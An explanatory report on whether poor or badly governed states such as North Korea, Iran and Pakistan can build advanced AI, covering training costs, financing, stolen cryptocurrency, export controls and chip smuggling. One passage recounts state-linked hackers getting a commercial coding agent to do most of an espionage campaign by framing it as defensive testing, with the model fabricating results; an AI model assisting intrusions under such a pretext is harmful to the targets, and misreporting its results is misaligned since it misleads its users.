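# Whether states with weak economies and institutions can develop advanced AI programs

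## What counts as a weak state and as an advanced AI program

The most advanced artificial intelligence (AI) today consists mostly of large models that read and write text, computer code and images. Companies in the United States and China make nearly all the best ones. Scholars of technology and international security ask whether a poor, declining or badly governed state could also build such systems, most often about countries like North Korea, Iran, Russia, Ukraine, Pakistan and Cuba. "Developing AI" may mean adjusting a downloaded model to a country's own language or training a rival to the best American model, and these efforts have little in common. "Weak" may refer to a country's income, its government or its universities.

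### How large models work

A large language model is a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters, that are set during training. Engineers gather an enormous body of text, split it into tokens (words or parts of words), and have the model predict each token from the ones before it. If the model gave the correct token a probability p, its error is −log p, which is close to zero when p is near 1 and grows as p falls. The software calculates how much each parameter contributed to the error, shifts all of them slightly to reduce it, and repeats this across the whole body of text. This long stage is called pretraining. In the next stage, post-training, developers use worked examples and rewards to turn the text predictor into an assistant that follows instructions. *The Rise of Sovereign AI*, an online index from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS),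 a Washington think tank, lists the South Korean model A.X K1 as having 519 billion parameters and being pretrained on about 10 trillion tokens for some 73 days, using 1,024 to 1,536 chips.

Inference means running the finished model, with its parameters fixed, to produce an answer one token at a time. One answer takes almost no computing compared with training, but the total grows with the number of users, and the parameters have to fit in the chips' memory even to serve one user. Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to *Sovereign by necessity* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026). At one byte each, they fill 2,800 gigabytes, the combined memory of twenty of the chips that trained A.X K1.

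Compute is the calculation that training or inference takes, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single addition or multiplication. A common rule of thumb is that pretraining needs about six operations per token for every parameter in use. A.X K1 uses only 33 billion of its parameters at a time, so one pass through its text takes 6 × 33 billion × 10 trillion, or roughly 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The American export controls drawn up in January 2025 for the most advanced closed models set the threshold at 10²⁶ FLOP, fifty times as much. Developers also count compute in chip-hours. *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (Prabhakar, Adarsh R S and colleagues, 2026) cites the 2.788 million chip-hours that DeepSeek, another Chinese company, reported for pretraining its V3 model of December 2024. The chips behind A.X K1, running day and night, would have logged between 1.8 and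 2.7 million. Neither figure covers all of a developer's compute. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI's inputs, gives separate estimates for research, training and inference at the largest firms in *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026).

AI chips are processors that carry out many of these operations at once. Most are graphics processing units (GPUs), and the American company Nvidia dominates their design. Training requires thousands of chips to work as one machine over very fast connections, so a country's total stock of chips can overstate its capacity to train models. Prabhakar and colleagues distinguish scientific supercomputers, private company clusters and commercial cloud regions, and they warn that a machine's place in a published ranking does not establish that it suits model training or that outsiders may use it.

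An open-weight model is one whose developer publishes its weights, which are roughly its parameters, so anyone with enough hardware can run and change it. With a closed model, users send requests to the developer's computers, and the developer or its government can end the service. For example, in June 2026 the US Commerce Department told the American company Anthropic to obtain licences before supplying its two most advanced models to any foreigner. Woodward and Rogoyski recount that the company could not sort its users by nationality at short notice, so it switched the models off for everyone. Broad access to one of them returned on 1 July. No government can switch off open weights that someone else has already downloaded, but having the weights does not give a user the skill to make the next model.

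### Four levels of ambition

Frontier training means training a general-purpose model from scratch to be about as capable as the best in existence, and then keeping pace as the best models improve, which is harder. In May 2023 the top American model was OpenAI's GPT-4, with just over 1,300 points on Arena, a site where users vote on models' answers. By March 2026 it was Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, only 39 points ahead of the best Chinese model, according to Fortune (2026), reporting on Stanford University's annual AI Index. Three months later Anthropic had newer models, the ones Washington restricted. A country that trained a model equal to GPT-4 today would be far behind.

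Lagging training means building from scratch a model that matches what the leaders had a year or more earlier. Switzerland's Apertus is an example. As of June 2026, CNAS counted 21 government-backed projects outside the United States and China that train models from scratch below the frontier, more than double the number at the end of 2024. Its report *Sovereign AI's Second Wave Is Coming Into View* (2026) finds that all of them lag far behind the frontier and that about two-thirds have fewer than 70 billion parameters. Lagging training gets easier with time even when a country makes no progress, because better methods halve the compute needed for a given level of performance roughly every eight months. Woodward and Rogoyski conclude that a determined state can always build last year's model. That probably overstates what some states can do, because it assumes they have the engineers and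 chips.

Adaptation starts from a model that someone else trained and adjusts it to local language, data or tasks. The Swiss canton of Ticino fine-tuned Apertus (trained it further on a small set of chosen examples) to translate confidential documents. According to CNAS, the result outperforms Llama Scout, a model from the American company Meta, at this task, though Apertus itself performs below the frontier. The amount of work involved varies widely. The methodology memo for CNAS's *Sovereign AI Index* (2026) uses separate labels for models that went through more pretraining on raw text before fine-tuning, models that developers only fine-tuned, and models with no disclosed changes ("deployed"). A minister may call any of these a national model. The essay *Open Weights and Sovereign AI* reports that, of the 40 model projects in the index's spring 2026 edition whose backers disclosed a method,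 17 trained from scratch, 19 built on an open-weight model and 4 did both.

A narrow application uses a small or borrowed model for one job, such as guiding a drone, reading satellite images or helping hackers. In September 2025 Anthropic detected a group, which it attributed with high confidence to the Chinese state, using Anthropic's coding agent for espionage against about thirty organisations. Instead of training a model, the hackers built a program around the commercial one and got it to cooperate by presenting the work as defensive testing. The model did an estimated 80 to 90% of the tactical work, from scouting networks to sorting stolen data. Woodward and Rogoyski report that a small number of the intrusions succeeded, that the tools were largely open source, and that the model fabricated results often enough that people had to check its output. China is one of the two AI powers,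 but the method needed little that only such a power has.

States do not have to reach these levels in order. A narrow application may serve a government at war better than a mediocre general model. *AI Sovereignty, Diffusion, and Risk*, a memo on a June 2026 workshop from Stanford's Program on Geopolitics, Technology, and Governance, reports that officials in many capitals have often not worked out which uses need frontier AI and which can make do with "good enough" AI. It adds that many national projects lack clear funding and technical expertise, so the announcement of a program is weak evidence that a working one exists.

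### Who holds the frontier now

CNAS puts 90% of the computing power for frontier AI in the United States and China, a figure that comes from Epoch AI rather than CNAS's own index. Epoch AI found that as of May 2025 about three-quarters of the performance of the world's GPU clusters was in the United States and 15% in China. Its dataset covered only an estimated 10 to 20% of all cluster performance, and Epoch AI has since retired it, though it thought the distribution broadly representative. Epoch AI's newer *Geopolitics of AI* uses customs records to estimate that 72% of the AI compute added since 2022 ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including the chips China makes itself. The methods differ, so the drop from 90% to 82% need not mean that compute has spread. By either estimate, all other countries together have between a tenth and a fifth. Five American companies (Amazon,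 Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) held about 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025.

Woodward and Rogoyski cite the April 2026 CNAS index for the claim that all fifty top-ranked models come from the United States and China. CNAS's August update has the weaker wording "virtually all" and cites a public leaderboard. Stanford's AI Index counts differently, listing 50 top models from the United States and 30 from China. None of these counts puts a third country near the lead.

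CNAS does measure effort elsewhere, and by mid-2026 it had counted 184 projects in 67 countries. To enter its index, a project needs a documented government commitment, an explicit aim of national self-reliance, and public money or in-kind resources. Where the budget is public, it must be at least $2 million for infrastructure or $250,000 for models and data. Routine purchases of commercial AI don't count. Pakistan entered for the first time in 2026, and Ukraine appears with a defence data platform. These rules suit governments that publish their plans, but they would miss a secret military program in North Korea or Iran because CNAS excludes any project it cannot verify from public sources. A closed state's absence from the index is therefore poor evidence that it is doing nothing.

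### Three kinds of weakness

A small or shrinking economy limits what a government can buy. Total output matters for a project with a large fixed cost. Output per head matters too, because poor people have less income left to tax after buying food and fuel, and because skilled people leave for better pay. A state with weak institutions has low state capacity, meaning its government cannot reliably raise money, hire competent staff or carry out its decisions, sometimes because officials answer to a ruler personally rather than to rules. A thin scientific base means too few trained researchers, laboratories and universities to do the work, even with enough money and sensible decisions.

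Writers often run the three together as "fragile" or "backward", yet six countries that attract those words differ widely on each.

| Country | GDP | GDP per head | Corruption Perceptions Index 2024 (0–100, higher is cleaner) | Research spending, share of GDP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Russia | $2.2 trillion | $15,000 | 22 | 0.9% |
| Iran | $440 billion | $4,800 | 23 | 0.8% |
| Pakistan | $370 billion | $1,500 | 27 | 0.2% |
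| Ukraine | $190 billion | $5,400 | 35 | 0.3% |
| Cuba | $107 billion (2020) | $9,500 (2020) | 41 | 0.3–0.5% |
| North Korea | $32 billion | $1,250 | 15 | no comparable figure |

The figures are rounded and reliable only to an order of magnitude. GDP is the World Bank's figure for 2024 unless the table gives another year. The research shares, which governments report to UNESCO, date from between 2019 and 2023. All the North Korean figures are outside estimates. Those for output come from South Korea's central bank, which values the North's production at southern prices, and United Nations estimates are roughly half as large. Cuba's output is a genuine statistic, but it is converted at the official rate of one peso to the dollar, which overstates what the country could buy abroad. Iran's output figure also depends heavily on the exchange rate, and it predates the 2026 war. Ukraine's figure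 per head depends on a guess at how many people remain in the country. The corruption scores, from Transparency International, combine surveys and expert judgements, so they are estimates for every country.

Russia has by far the largest economy of the six states and spends the largest share of it on research, yet it scores worse on corruption than Pakistan, where income per person is a tenth of Russia's. Ukraine and Pakistan each spend between $500 million and $750 million a year on research, although Pakistan has about six times as many people. Iran, with an economy only slightly larger than Pakistan's, spends about $3.5 billion. Cuba has the best corruption score, but its economy is collapsing.

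Corruption scores are an imperfect measure of institutional strength. China scored 43 in the same index, only two points above Cuba, yet it trains frontier models. Its research spending, about 2.6% of a much larger economy, seems to be the more important difference. North Korea has the lowest score of the six and has built nuclear weapons. Prabhakar and colleagues, who compared the AI policies of seven countries and the European Union, declined to rank political conditions on a single stability scale because their sources did not support a comparable measure. They are similarly cautious about GDP, which measures the size of an economy but not how much its government spends on AI or how well it spends the money.

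## The cost of a frontier program and what a poor state can raise

Developers of AI models pay for chips and the servers that hold them, for the network that joins the servers, for electricity and for staff. They pay for these during the run that produces the finished model and also during the experiments and failed runs that come before it. As a sum, the cost of a model is roughly

cost = k × (chips + servers + networking + energy for the final run) + staff

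where k is how many times more computing the whole project uses than the final run alone. The hardware is hard to price because the machines outlast the run. An accountant can charge the model for the wear on them or for what they cost to buy, and the two answers may differ by a factor of twenty.

### The cost of a run and the price of a cluster

Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024), in *The rising costs of training frontier AI models*, charged each run only for the value that its machines lost while it lasted. They looked up what the hardware cost to buy and assumed that it loses value as newer chips offer more computing per dollar, a gain of about 38% a year. Their formula comes to roughly

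amortized hardware cost = 0.32 × value of the hardware at the start × length of the run in years

Training a model for 90 days on a $1 billion cluster reduces the cluster's value by about $80 million. That loss counts as the cost of the run, but someone still has to raise the full $1 billion. Cottier and colleagues estimated that GPT-4's final training run cost $40 million, including electricity, and that the hardware cost $800 million to buy.

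The lower figure applies to a firm that owns a cluster and will use it again. A firm that rents doesn't have to buy the hardware but pays more per hour, on average about twice the amortized cost in Cottier and colleagues' comparison. MiniMax, a Chinese developer, rents all the computing it uses for research and development. A government that foreign cloud companies refuse to serve has to buy the whole cluster before it can train anything. It can spread that expense only by keeping the machines busy for years, which takes a series of projects and the staff to run them.

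Clusters have grown a great deal since GPT-4. The largest in March 2025 was Colossus, owned by Elon Musk's xAI. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) estimates that it had 200,000 chips, needed 300 megawatts of power and contained $7 billion worth of hardware, or $3.5 billion per 100,000 chips. Woodward and Rogoyski give $3 billion to $5 billion per 100,000 chips and nearly $40 billion for a one-gigawatt data centre, but both figures rest partly on a consultancy called Deluair. The Colossus estimate supports the first figure. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* gives a similar figure for the second, $38 billion up front plus $0.9 billion a year in running costs.

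Epoch AI puts the full cost at about $8.5 billion a year, including the purchase price spread over the life of the equipment, or $13 billion if the servers last only three years. The estimate assumes an American owner who buys grid power at about 8 cents per kilowatt-hour, and it excludes the cost of building power plants, so a country with an unreliable grid would pay more.

Evidence on the size of k is thinner. Cottier and colleagues examined four models in detail and assumed that experiments and failures raise the total computing to between 1.2 and 4 times that of the final run. For GPT-4, this brought the hardware cost to about $90 million. Across the four models, hardware made up 47 to 64% of the total cost, staff 29 to 49% (including their shares in the company) and energy 2 to 6%. Low wages would therefore save a poor state less than half the total, even if its engineers worked for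 nothing.

More recent accounts point to a larger k. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on compute for research and development in 2024 and used only 9.6% of it on the final runs of models it released. The share was 12.3% at Z.ai and 22.6% at MiniMax, two Chinese companies that disclosed their spending when they listed in Hong Kong in January 2026. These shares would imply a k between about 4 and 10. The comparison is loose, because R&D budgets also cover basic research and unreleased models. Chips also stand idle more often during experiments, so spending on experiments overstates the amount of calculation they involve.

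A country that follows the leaders might hope to skip most of the experiments, since it can learn what succeeds from published work and finished models. MiniMax's higher share fits that idea but Z.ai's does not, and Denain and Wu think three companies are too few to tell whether it is right. Both companies spent modest sums on R&D compute in a year, $141 million for MiniMax and $216 million for Z.ai. But they rent most or all of their computing and recruit in a country with many experienced engineers, so another state might not get the same results for the same money.

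Epoch AI estimates from press reports that Anthropic, a frontier AI company, spent $9.7 billion in 2025: $4.1 billion on compute for research and training, $2.7 billion on running models for customers, and $2.9 billion on staff and everything else. In the third quarter of 2026 alone, the company spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure.

### How fast the cost grows

Cottier and colleagues found that the amortized cost of training the most compute-intensive models grew by a factor of 2.4 a year from 2016, with a 90% confidence interval of 2.0 to 2.9. On that trend, the largest training runs would cost more than $1 billion by 2027. Woodward and Rogoyski cite both this rate and Epoch AI's faster estimate, a factor of 3.5 a year since 2020. The November 2026 update of Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* keeps the 3.5 estimate, which roughly matches its other figures. Training compute has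 grown by a factor of 5 a year and the amount of compute a dollar buys by a factor of 1.49, which implies that cost has grown by a factor of about 3.4 a year.

Other measures of cost growth range from 1.9 to 4 times a year. Using Epoch AI's database, the writer Dror Poleg finds that the most expensive known run cost about ten times as much in July 2026 as in 2023, roughly doubling each year. But the database covers only a subset of models and may lack some of the most expensive. Pilz and colleagues estimate that the hardware cost of leading clusters grows 1.9 times a year. Total spending on compute has risen faster, by 4 times a year at Anthropic and 3 times at OpenAI. A rate of 2.4 is in the lower half of this range, so it does not exaggerate the difficulty for a poor state.

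Suppose a state can spend $1 billion a year on AI and that this is enough to keep up today. The assumption is generous, given what Anthropic spends. The table shows the cost of keeping up alongside two budgets, one that stays constant and one that falls 5% a year with the economy.

| Years from now | Cost of keeping up | Constant budget | Budget in a shrinking economy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $1.0 billion | $1.0 billion | $1.0 billion |
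| 1 | $2.4 billion | $1.0 billion | $0.95 billion |
| 2 | $5.8 billion | $1.0 billion | $0.90 billion |
| 3 | $13.8 billion | $1.0 billion | $0.86 billion |
| 4 | $33.2 billion | $1.0 billion | $0.81 billion |

After three years, the state with a constant budget would need nearly 14 times its budget, the one in decline 16 times, and one whose economy grew 5% a year 12 times. Economic growth or decline therefore makes little difference over a few years. A collapsing currency does more damage because the chips are imported. If the declining state's currency also lost half its value against the dollar, the state would need 32 times its budget.

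With computing per dollar improving by a factor of 1.49 a year, a constant budget of $1 billion buys 3.3 times as much computing after three years, and the state's models would improve. Over the same period, the compute behind frontier models would grow 125-fold if it kept to its trend, so the state would still fall behind the leaders.

### Whether a dictatorship can concentrate its resources

A dictatorship doesn't have to spend like a democracy, and could cut other programs to put a tenth of its economy into one project. North Korea has done something like this with its armed forces, which the US State Department estimates take between a fifth and a quarter of its output.

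Concentrating a state's resources on AI raises the budget once, while the cost of a frontier program keeps rising. With that cost multiplying by 2.4 each year, the gain from doubling the budget lasts log 2 ÷ log 2.4 = 0.79 years, or a little over nine months, before the state is as far behind as it was. The gain from raising AI spending from 1% to 10% of the economy lasts about two years and seven months. To repeat it, the ruler would have to spend 100% of the economy on computers, which no government can do. This kind of effort suits a nuclear weapons program better, because the design of a basic bomb does not become more expensive every year.

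The reply would be stronger if growth at the frontier slowed. Woodward and Rogoyski think it may already be slowing as power, capital and data replace the supply of chips as the main limits. A patient dictatorship might then narrow the gap. But because it would have to replace its chips every few years, a one-gigawatt site would still cost $8.5 billion a year, more than a quarter of North Korea's output.

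Companies can obtain computing infrastructure without paying the full price up front, an option that poor states mostly lack. In November 2025 Anthropic, with less than $9 billion in annualized revenue, announced a $50 billion plan for computing infrastructure. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) identifies nearly $50 billion of debt behind the plan. For the chips, investors committed $34.5 billion to a separate company that buys them and leases them to Anthropic. Broadcom, which supplies the chips with Google, promised to cover most of the losses on $30 billion of that sum if Anthropic stopped paying. Most of the loans covered by the promise carry 5.75% interest. The loans without it, which are also last in line for repayment, carry 8.5%.

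A poor government has to pay for most of a computing cluster out of current income or savings because it has trouble borrowing. North Korea stopped repaying Western banks decades ago. Sanctions shut Iran out of Western capital markets, and Pakistan can borrow but has depended on one International Monetary Fund (IMF) program after another. None of them has a large technology company willing to guarantee its debts. Lenders to Anthropic could repossess the chips and sell them, which would be difficult in Pyongyang or Tehran.

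### What North Korea, Pakistan and Iran could pay

The table sets the price of a 2025 frontier cluster and of a one-gigawatt site against the resources of three states.

| | North Korea | Pakistan | Iran |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDP | $32 billion | $370 billion | $440 billion |
| Military spending | $6–8 billion | $10 billion | $8 billion |
| Goods exports | $0.36 billion | $32 billion | about $100 billion |
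| Colossus hardware ($7 billion), share of GDP | 22% | 1.9% | 1.6% |
| Colossus hardware, share of a year's exports | 1,900% | 22% | 7% |
| One-gigawatt site ($38 billion), share of GDP | 119% | 10% | 9% |

The military spending figures for Pakistan and Iran are for 2024 and come from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute. The North Korean range multiplies the State Department's estimates of military spending as a share of GDP by the South Korean estimate of GDP, so it is subject to the uncertainty in both. The figure for North Korea's exports is a 2024 estimate by KOTRA, the South Korean trade agency, which uses trading partners' customs records and leaves out arms and most smuggling. The figure for Iran's exports includes oil and predates the 2026 war.

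Colossus looks affordable for Pakistan and Iran, since it would cost each just under 2% of one year's GDP, less than Pakistan spends on its armed forces. A one-gigawatt frontier data centre would be much harder to afford. Over its life, it would cost Pakistan, Iran and North Korea each about as much per year as their militaries do, and Anthropic's spending on compute is already running at about $40 billion a year. For North Korea, even Colossus would take more than a fifth of one year's GDP, and that share means little because no chip seller would accept most of the country's output as payment.

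### Why hard currency runs out first

Within its own economy, a government can print money, raise taxes, conscript labourers to dig foundations and assign mathematicians to a laboratory at whatever wage it chooses. But a chip company in California or a smuggler in Shenzhen will want dollars or another currency they can spend, which a state gets by exporting, borrowing, receiving money from its citizens abroad or stealing.

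A country needs hard currency to pay for much of an AI program. Epoch AI estimates that servers account for 60% of the total cost of ownership of a one-gigawatt site, not counting networking equipment. None of the three countries makes AI chips that could replace imported ones at this scale. Conscription and low wages can lower the cost of buildings, cooling and staff, but imported equipment costs at least as much in Karachi as in Texas. GDP estimates that adjust for low local prices are therefore misleading here. They make Pakistan's economy look about four times as large, which is a reasonable guide to how many engineers it can employ but not to how many chips it can buy.

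Most of a poor country's hard currency is also already committed. Pakistan imports far more goods, mainly fuel, machinery and food, than it exports, and covers the gap with the roughly $38 billion a year that Pakistanis abroad send home. When the gap widens too far, the government turns to the IMF, which in September 2024 agreed to lend it about $7 billion over 37 months in return for higher taxes and other reforms. The hardware in Colossus cost about as much as that whole loan, and a finance minister could not easily spend such a sum on chips while asking the public to accept higher electricity bills.

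Iran earns much more, mostly from oil, but it cannot spend all of the money freely. Sanctions force it to sell most of its crude to China at a discount, and much of the payment stays in Chinese accounts or comes back as Chinese goods. Iran could spend such money on Chinese chips if Beijing allowed it, but it could not openly buy American ones.

North Korea's shortage is the most severe. Its recorded exports fell from about $2.8 billion in 2016 to $360 million in 2024, after the United Nations banned most of its coal, textile and seafood sales. In 2024 it still imported goods worth about $2.3 billion. Since it can't borrow, it has to cover the difference of nearly $2 billion with income that trade statistics don't record. One source is arms sales to Russia, estimated at anywhere from under $2 billion to more than $10 billion since 2023, though Russia appears to pay largely in oil, food and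 military technology. Another is IT workers who take remote jobs under false identities. They bring in $250 million to $600 million a year, according to a United Nations panel that monitored the sanctions until 2024. North Korean hackers bring in more than the IT workers do by stealing cryptocurrency.

### Stolen cryptocurrency as state income

Cryptocurrency suits a sanctioned state because the state can move it without a bank. A thief who obtains the digital keys to an exchange's funds can transfer the funds within minutes, and nobody can reverse the transfer. The thief then has to launder the money by moving it through many accounts and services until buyers can no longer tell where it came from, and then sell it for ordinary currency.

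Chainalysis, a company that traces cryptocurrency payments, estimates that North Korean hackers stole about $430 million in 2021, $1.7 billion in 2022, $660 million in 2023, $1.3 billion in 2024 and $2.0 billion in 2025. The totals depend on which thefts the company attributes to North Korea, and it revises them; its first estimate for 2023 was $1.0 billion. Even so, the 2025 figure is more than five times North Korea's recorded exports for 2024.

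Most of that year's total came from one theft in February 2025, when hackers took about $1.5 billion from Bybit, an exchange in Dubai. They had broken into the computer of a developer at the company whose software Bybit used to approve transfers. They then altered what Bybit's staff saw on their screens, so the staff approved the theft believing it was a routine transfer. Within a week the FBI attributed the theft to a North Korean group it calls TraderTraitor. Two months later Bybit's chief executive said that less than 4% of the money was frozen and that investigators had lost track of about 28%.

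In October 2026 the same group stole about $6.3 billion from Binance, the world's largest exchange, according to the FBI. The Associated Press' *FBI says US has seized $1.2 billion worth of cryptocurrency* (2026) calls it the biggest cryptocurrency theft in history. The response was faster than after Bybit, and by mid-November the US government and private companies had frozen more than $2.7 billion. The AP headline overstates the legal position. The Korea Times' *US obtains court approval to seize, restrain over $1.2 bil. stolen* (2026) explains that the Justice Department had court authorisation to seize or restrain $1.2 billion of the frozen money. A judge would normally still have to decide who has a legitimate claim to it. The hackers were still laundering the roughly $3.6 billion that had not been frozen.

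That remainder is about what 100,000 of the chips in Colossus would cost, so this time North Korea may have stolen enough to pay for a large cluster. The money would buy fewer chips in practice, because launderers take a share that outsiders cannot measure, investigators may freeze more of it, and a buyer who evades export controls pays more than the list price. Even without these losses, it would buy at most 7% of the computing capacity of xAI's Colossus 2, the largest AI data centre in late 2026, which is equivalent to 1.5 million such chips.

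Nobody outside the North Korean government knows what share of the stolen money goes to AI, and AI has strong competition for it. American officials say the thefts pay for weapons. The United Nations panel reported in 2024, citing a member state, that cyber operations supplied about half of North Korea's foreign income and financed 40% of its programs for weapons of mass destruction. The government also has to pay for the imports of fuel and consumer goods that keep the elite loyal.

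As a rough calculation, suppose that laundering and seizures cost North Korea a quarter of the $2 billion it stole in 2025 and that its leaders gave a tenth of the rest to AI. The program would receive $150 million, slightly more than MiniMax spent on R&D compute in a year. On the same assumptions, the unfrozen money from Binance would provide $270 million. Neither sum would cover three days of Anthropic's compute spending in late 2026, but either would pay for narrow applications and for adapting open-weight models, and perhaps for training models that lag the frontier if North Korea could turn the money into chips.

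The income is also erratic. From 2023 to 2026, North Korea's thefts grew about ninefold, or roughly 2.1 times a year, almost as fast as the cost of frontier training. But that growth depends on two very large thefts, and it can continue only if the hackers keep finding poorly secured exchanges that hold billions. Nobody will lend North Korea money against future thefts, whereas Anthropic could borrow for five years of chips because lenders expected its customers to keep paying.

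## Chips and electricity

A government that has raised hard currency still has to find someone willing to sell it AI chips and then keep them running. Companies in a handful of rich countries make the chips, and the US government decides who may buy most of them. A state can produce its own electricity, though several weak states cannot meet their current demand.

### Who makes AI chips

No country makes the best AI chips by itself. American companies, chiefly Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon, design most of them, and TSMC in Taiwan manufactures nearly all of those designs. The processors need high-bandwidth memory (HBM) to supply data fast enough. SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States make almost all of the newest HBM. Only the Dutch company ASML builds the extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines that print the finest circuits. Egan (2025) argues in *Global Compute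 and National Security* that because this supply chain is physical and has few suppliers, governments can control compute much more easily than algorithms and know-how.

China has tried hardest to replace the chip supply chain with its own. Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs* describes how SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer, makes AI processors for Huawei without EUV machines. SMIC uses an older kind of lithography and exposes a single layer several times, which adds steps and ruins more chips. By early 2025, SMIC had reportedly raised the usable share of Huawei's AI chips from 20% to 40%. SMIC still relied on foreign toolmakers to service its machines, and Huawei relied on Korean memory that the US had just barred from sale to China.

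China has put close to $100 billion into its chip industry through one state fund, about three times North Korea's annual economic output, but the results so far are small. The Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank, cites an estimate that Huawei will make the equivalent of 62,000 to 160,000 of Nvidia's B300 chips in 2026, against 6.89 million for the United States. Huawei's output could stay near 1% of Nvidia's through 2028 if it uses only Chinese-made memory, according to Epoch AI. North Korea's chip industry uses manufacturing processes that leading chipmakers abandoned decades ago.

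### What American export rules deny

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) requires licences for exports of advanced AI chips to about 45 countries. Its rules also cover chips made in Taiwan, because they are made with American technology. The rules are strictest for countries under a US arms embargo, including North Korea, Iran, Cuba and Russia. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026), a law firm's summary, explains that BIS presumes it will deny direct sales to them. China has a limited route to lower-performance chips through case-by-case review, which the other embargoed countries lack. BIS (2026) confirmed in May that a company whose ultimate parent has its headquarters in an embargoed country needs a licence wherever the company is located, so a Russian firm cannot avoid the requirement by opening a subsidiary in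 Dubai.

BIS's *Supplement No. 1 to Part 740*, the official list of country groups, gives Pakistan three restricted designations, at least one of which triggers the licence requirement for AI chips. Pakistan is not under a US arms embargo. In November 2026 BIS added Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil to the countries that need licences, because it suspects that chips sold there end up elsewhere.

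Most poor countries face no such barrier. Kenya, Nigeria and Bangladesh are in no restricted group, so a company there can generally buy advanced chips without a licence if it does not pass them on to an embargoed customer. The Biden administration's January 2025 AI Diffusion Rule would have capped what most of the world could import. BIS never enforced it and formally rescinded it in November 2026, according to Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026). Some of the world's poorest states, such as Somalia, South Sudan and Haiti, are on the embargo list, but for the rest the obstacle is price. A rich state friendly with Washington can get far more chips. In May 2025 the United Arab Emirates reached a deal to import 500,000 advanced Nvidia chips a year, enough for two and a half clusters the size of Colossus.

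### Buying, renting, making and smuggling chips

A state can buy chips openly, rent time on chips owned by others, make its own or smuggle them. Researchers have not published counts for North Korea, Iran or Cuba, but they have for China, which has far more money and engineers. China's figures therefore suggest an upper limit on what a weaker state could obtain. Researchers usually count chips in H100-equivalents, which measure other chips against Nvidia's H100 of 2022.

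Most of the world's AI chips are bought openly. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026) reported a total of more than 15 million H100 equivalents in January 2026.

Renting computing power appeals to a state that cannot import hardware, and until recently export rules allowed much of it. In one case, first reported by the Wall Street Journal and described by Tom's Hardware, a Shanghai startup used 2,300 of Nvidia's newest chips in a data centre in Jakarta, and lawyers considered the arrangement legal. The total amount China rents is unknown, but the essay *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* estimates it at between 670,000 and 9 million H100-equivalents.

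The November 2026 rule closes part of this gap. A supplier now needs a licence to ship advanced chips to any data centre, anywhere, if it knows that the centre will provide companies from embargoed countries with more than a set amount of computing power. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) cites a calculation that puts this limit at about 750 H100s. If the data centre will not identify its customers, the rule presumes that the supplier knows. The Jakarta arrangement would provide more than three times the limit even if its chips were only H100s. Cuba and Iran cannot count on American providers even below the limit, because the Treasury Department embargoes both countries. They could still rent Chinese chips from a Chinese company if Beijing allowed it and the company had spare capacity.

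A state without a chip factory could in theory design its own processor and pay a foreign company to make it. But under the new rule, foreign factories need a licence to hand over advanced chips from designers that BIS has not approved or authorised. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) notes that designers in most countries outside the main export-control alliances, including Israel, cannot qualify as authorised. A Pakistani or Iranian design firm would have even less chance of qualifying.

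The most careful estimate of chip smuggling is Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), which puts the total that reached China by the end of 2025 at 660,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. That is about a third of China's compute but only 3% of the world's. Indictments and press investigations account for almost 300,000, most of them from two alleged schemes, and courts have not yet tested many of the allegations. To get from known cases to a total, Epoch AI assumed that investigators detect about a quarter of the traffic, a rate it based partly on tax evasion and corporate fraud. The true rate could be anywhere from 10% to 80%. A separate calculation from the number of dealers inside China gave a similar total. Epoch AI also found that trade records point to large flows, with China recording $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025 while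 Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports.

A small sanctioned state would struggle to obtain as many smuggled chips as China does. Smugglers into China serve a large commercial market where reselling the chips is legal and dozens of dealers compete. One dealer described orders of 200 to 300 chips at a time. A cluster of 100,000 H100s would equal 15% of all the chips smuggled into China. Smuggling on that scale attracts investigators, who can often trace a repeat offender's earlier shipments after catching them.

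Smuggled chips are also expensive. Two sales in Epoch AI's list work out at roughly $50,000 per H100-equivalent. At that price, the $150 million a year that North Korea might spare for AI from its cryptocurrency thefts would buy about 3,000 H100-equivalents a year.

### How long a training run would take

An H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second at the precision developers commonly use for training. Chips spend much of their time waiting for data or for one another, so a well-run cluster might deliver 40% of its theoretical peak. For 1,000 chips, that gives

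1,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 = 4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per second

In its model database, Epoch AI estimates that training GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP and that training Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025, took about 5 × 10²⁶. Dividing each total by the speed of the cluster used gives the length of the training run.

| Cluster | GPT-4 | Grok 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 750 H100s (the cloud limit) | 25 months | 53 years |
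| 1,000 H100s | 19 months | 40 years |
| 3,000 H100s (about $150 million smuggled) | 6 months | 13 years |
| 100,000 H100s | 6 days | 5 months |

The estimates for GPT-4 and Grok 4 rest on leaks and partial disclosures. The developers of most newer frontier models have disclosed too little for equally firm estimates. If the compute used in the largest training runs has kept growing fivefold a year, those of late 2026 would take more than 300 years on 1,000 chips.

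The 40% assumption is probably optimistic for a team without much experience. Pretraining the Korean model A.X K1 took roughly 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which 1,000 chips should finish in 58 days under that assumption, but its developers needed about 73 days with slightly more chips. Newer hardware would shorten training, since one of Nvidia's B200 chips does about 2.5 times as much computation as an H100. A state would also need less compute to match GPT-4 today, because training methods have improved.

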